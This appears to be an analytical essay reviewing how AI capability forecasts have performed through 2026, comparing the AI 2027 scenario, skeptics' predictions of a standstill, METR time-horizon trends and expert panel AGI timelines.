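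In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded the predictions its AI 2027 scenario had made for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace, where 100% means on schedule, and puts the overall pace at about 65%. The scenario reaches the start of 2027 after 21 months. At 65% of the pace, the same events would take 32 months and arrive around the end of 2027, and the scenario's ending would slip from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029.

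| | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Assistants that order food or book trips | Struggle to gain wide use | Struggled to gain wide use |

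Authors who grade their own predictions have a lot of choice in how they do it. The time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace of a trajectory taken from the authors' forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace of the graph they had originally shared, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw that graph, so 66% seems the fairer grade for what they were told. For the overall figure, the authors chose a less flattering method than a plain average of all 15 predictions, which would have given 75%. Seven of the predictions were about compute, and the authors didn't want compute to count for so much.

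AI Futures Project raised the grade to between 70% and 90% in August. But it had meanwhile dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the poor one on SWE-bench Verified, and some predictions about compute, so the increase is weaker evidence of a speed-up than it looks. It said its biggest numerical error was on public attention to AI. It also said it was wrong about China, where the scenario had the government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

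Of two predictions for the end of 2026, one has probably come true and the other seems to have missed. The scenario had the leading company taking in $55 billion a year. OpenAI was at $50 billion in late November, and Anthropic had overtaken it in the spring. The authors' model, run at the scenario's speed, also implied an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is for the easier 50% horizon, and even multiplying it by 2.3 to allow for bad timings gives only about half of the predicted 120 hours.

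Critics noticed the lag early. In August 2025, a commenter under tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that programming scores were already well below the scenario's trend. Naam is the harshest of these critics. His comparison with the companies' in-house data produced gaps of more than a hundredfold, but his method exaggerates the difference.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues then changed their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI had made progress there 1.7 times as fast, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this below 4%. They now think that in 2027 a company will probably have AI good enough to replace its human researchers.

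That is a large revision to base mainly on METR's heavily redacted assessment of a single company. The scenario has been about right on revenue, but it predicted faster gains in programming ability than have been measured. Its most distinctive claims are about 2027. Accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 would only modestly support those claims, since someone who expected ordinary steady progress could have been just as accurate.

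*Situational Awareness*, a long essay from 2024, is an older forecast of the same kind with a similar record. It predicted that AI would match human experts by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its main predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely downloadable models would fade away.

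### Predictions of a standstill

At the end of 2024, many people in the field were asking whether scaling was "hitting a wall". In November, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His claim held up for pretraining for more than a year, because the prediction error of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

The forecast that models would hit a wall and stop improving proved wrong within weeks. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, and the best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered the survey before the announcement. The people who talked of a wall were right that one method had stalled, but another took over.

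Doubts returned in August 2025 when GPT-5 disappointed many users. A commenter in the same discussion on tdo's page noted that GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, while the *AI 2027* graph showed four hours by the end of the year. He called GPT-5 probably the biggest release of 2025 and didn't expect any model that year to reach eight times its horizon. He was right, since the record was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026. By May 2026, however, the record was more than seven times GPT-5's horizon. His argument was a good one against the very steep *AI 2027* curve, but anyone who took it to mean that progress would stop would have been badly wrong.

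ryan_greenblatt drew a more careful conclusion that month. He had thought a 50% horizon of eight hours by August was possible, and the best model had reached little more than two. He concluded that progress was "probably somewhat faster than the historical rate" but without large jumps, and this has aged better than either extreme. Later claims of a slowdown have done no better than the wall. The S-curve that put the turning point in June 2025 failed within weeks of its publication. *METR Time Horizons*, which forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, has a year left to run.

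*My AI Predictions for 2027* is the most useful skeptical forecast because it lists definite predictions for the end of that year. So far, its predictions about models have fared very differently from those about the economy.

| Prediction for the end of 2027 | About | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No "important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident" | Models | Already wrong, after groundbreaking results in mathematics |
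| AI doesn't outperform most programmers | Models | In doubt, with a time horizon of 27 hours |
| AI won't "substantially speed up software development projects" | Economy | Open; programmers seem faster, but finished products arrive only moderately faster |
| AI hasn't taken many jobs "except in a few specific fields" | Economy | Holding; most surveyed firms report no effect on employment |

The *AI 2027* author who replied to the list agreed with most of it as a median forecast. So the two camps' forecasts were closer than their reputations suggest, at least in 2025. Skeptics have generally been more accurate about jobs and productivity than about what models can do, with revenue as the big exception.

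### Why long-range dates differ by decades

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates than the AI Futures Project. The institute asked when most of its panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor.

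The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. People often quote the 2050 date without mentioning that assumption. If you include the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the overall probability reaches 50% only in about 2057.

The question is also about what panelists will agree on, which isn't quite the same as what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* over this distinction, after readers objected to how it presented forecasts of panelists' later opinions.

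These experts don't seem to have extrapolated METR's trend. They expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, but if it kept doubling every 3.6 months from 1.5 hours in April 2026, it would get there in about January 2027. They must have expected growth to slow sharply, or given little weight to the recent pace.

Forecasts for the next year do little to settle disagreements about when human-level AI will arrive. In the survey for 2025, Epoch AI found no significant difference in how accurately people predicted benchmark scores between those who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take several decades, differ largely over what benchmarks mean. If benchmarks leave out most of what makes a worker useful, a forecaster can predict the scores perfectly and still expect human-level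 AI to be far off.

Two such people can end up far apart. In an invented example, both start from a 27-hour horizon in November 2026 and expect it to double every four months for the next year, to 216 hours.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in November 2027 | 216 hours | 216 hours |
| Doubling time after that | 4 months | 2 years |
| Horizon needed to replace an expert | 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 100 working years (200,000 hours) |
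| Date | End of 2028 | Mid-2047 |

The dates A and B forecast are more than 18 years apart, but no evidence from before November 2027 could show which forecast is right. Most of the gap comes from B's longer doubling time. With A's doubling time, B's date would be early 2031.

Both assumptions depend heavily on judgment. Daniel Kokotajlo, another *AI 2027* author, had thought an AI would need an 80% horizon of three years to replace a company's programmers. In early 2026, he cut that to one year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change to "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

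Long-range forecasts move with the mood of the field. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks a set of public forecasters, who mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. Everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. If forecasters were using all the available evidence, nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise next. They may instead be reacting to the latest models.

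Intermediate predictions let people test a long-range forecast before its date arrives. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic with making a dated forecast, but criticizes the forecast for lacking intermediate predictions and precise terms. The article tries to supply both, and puts the chance of Anthropic being right at about 6%.
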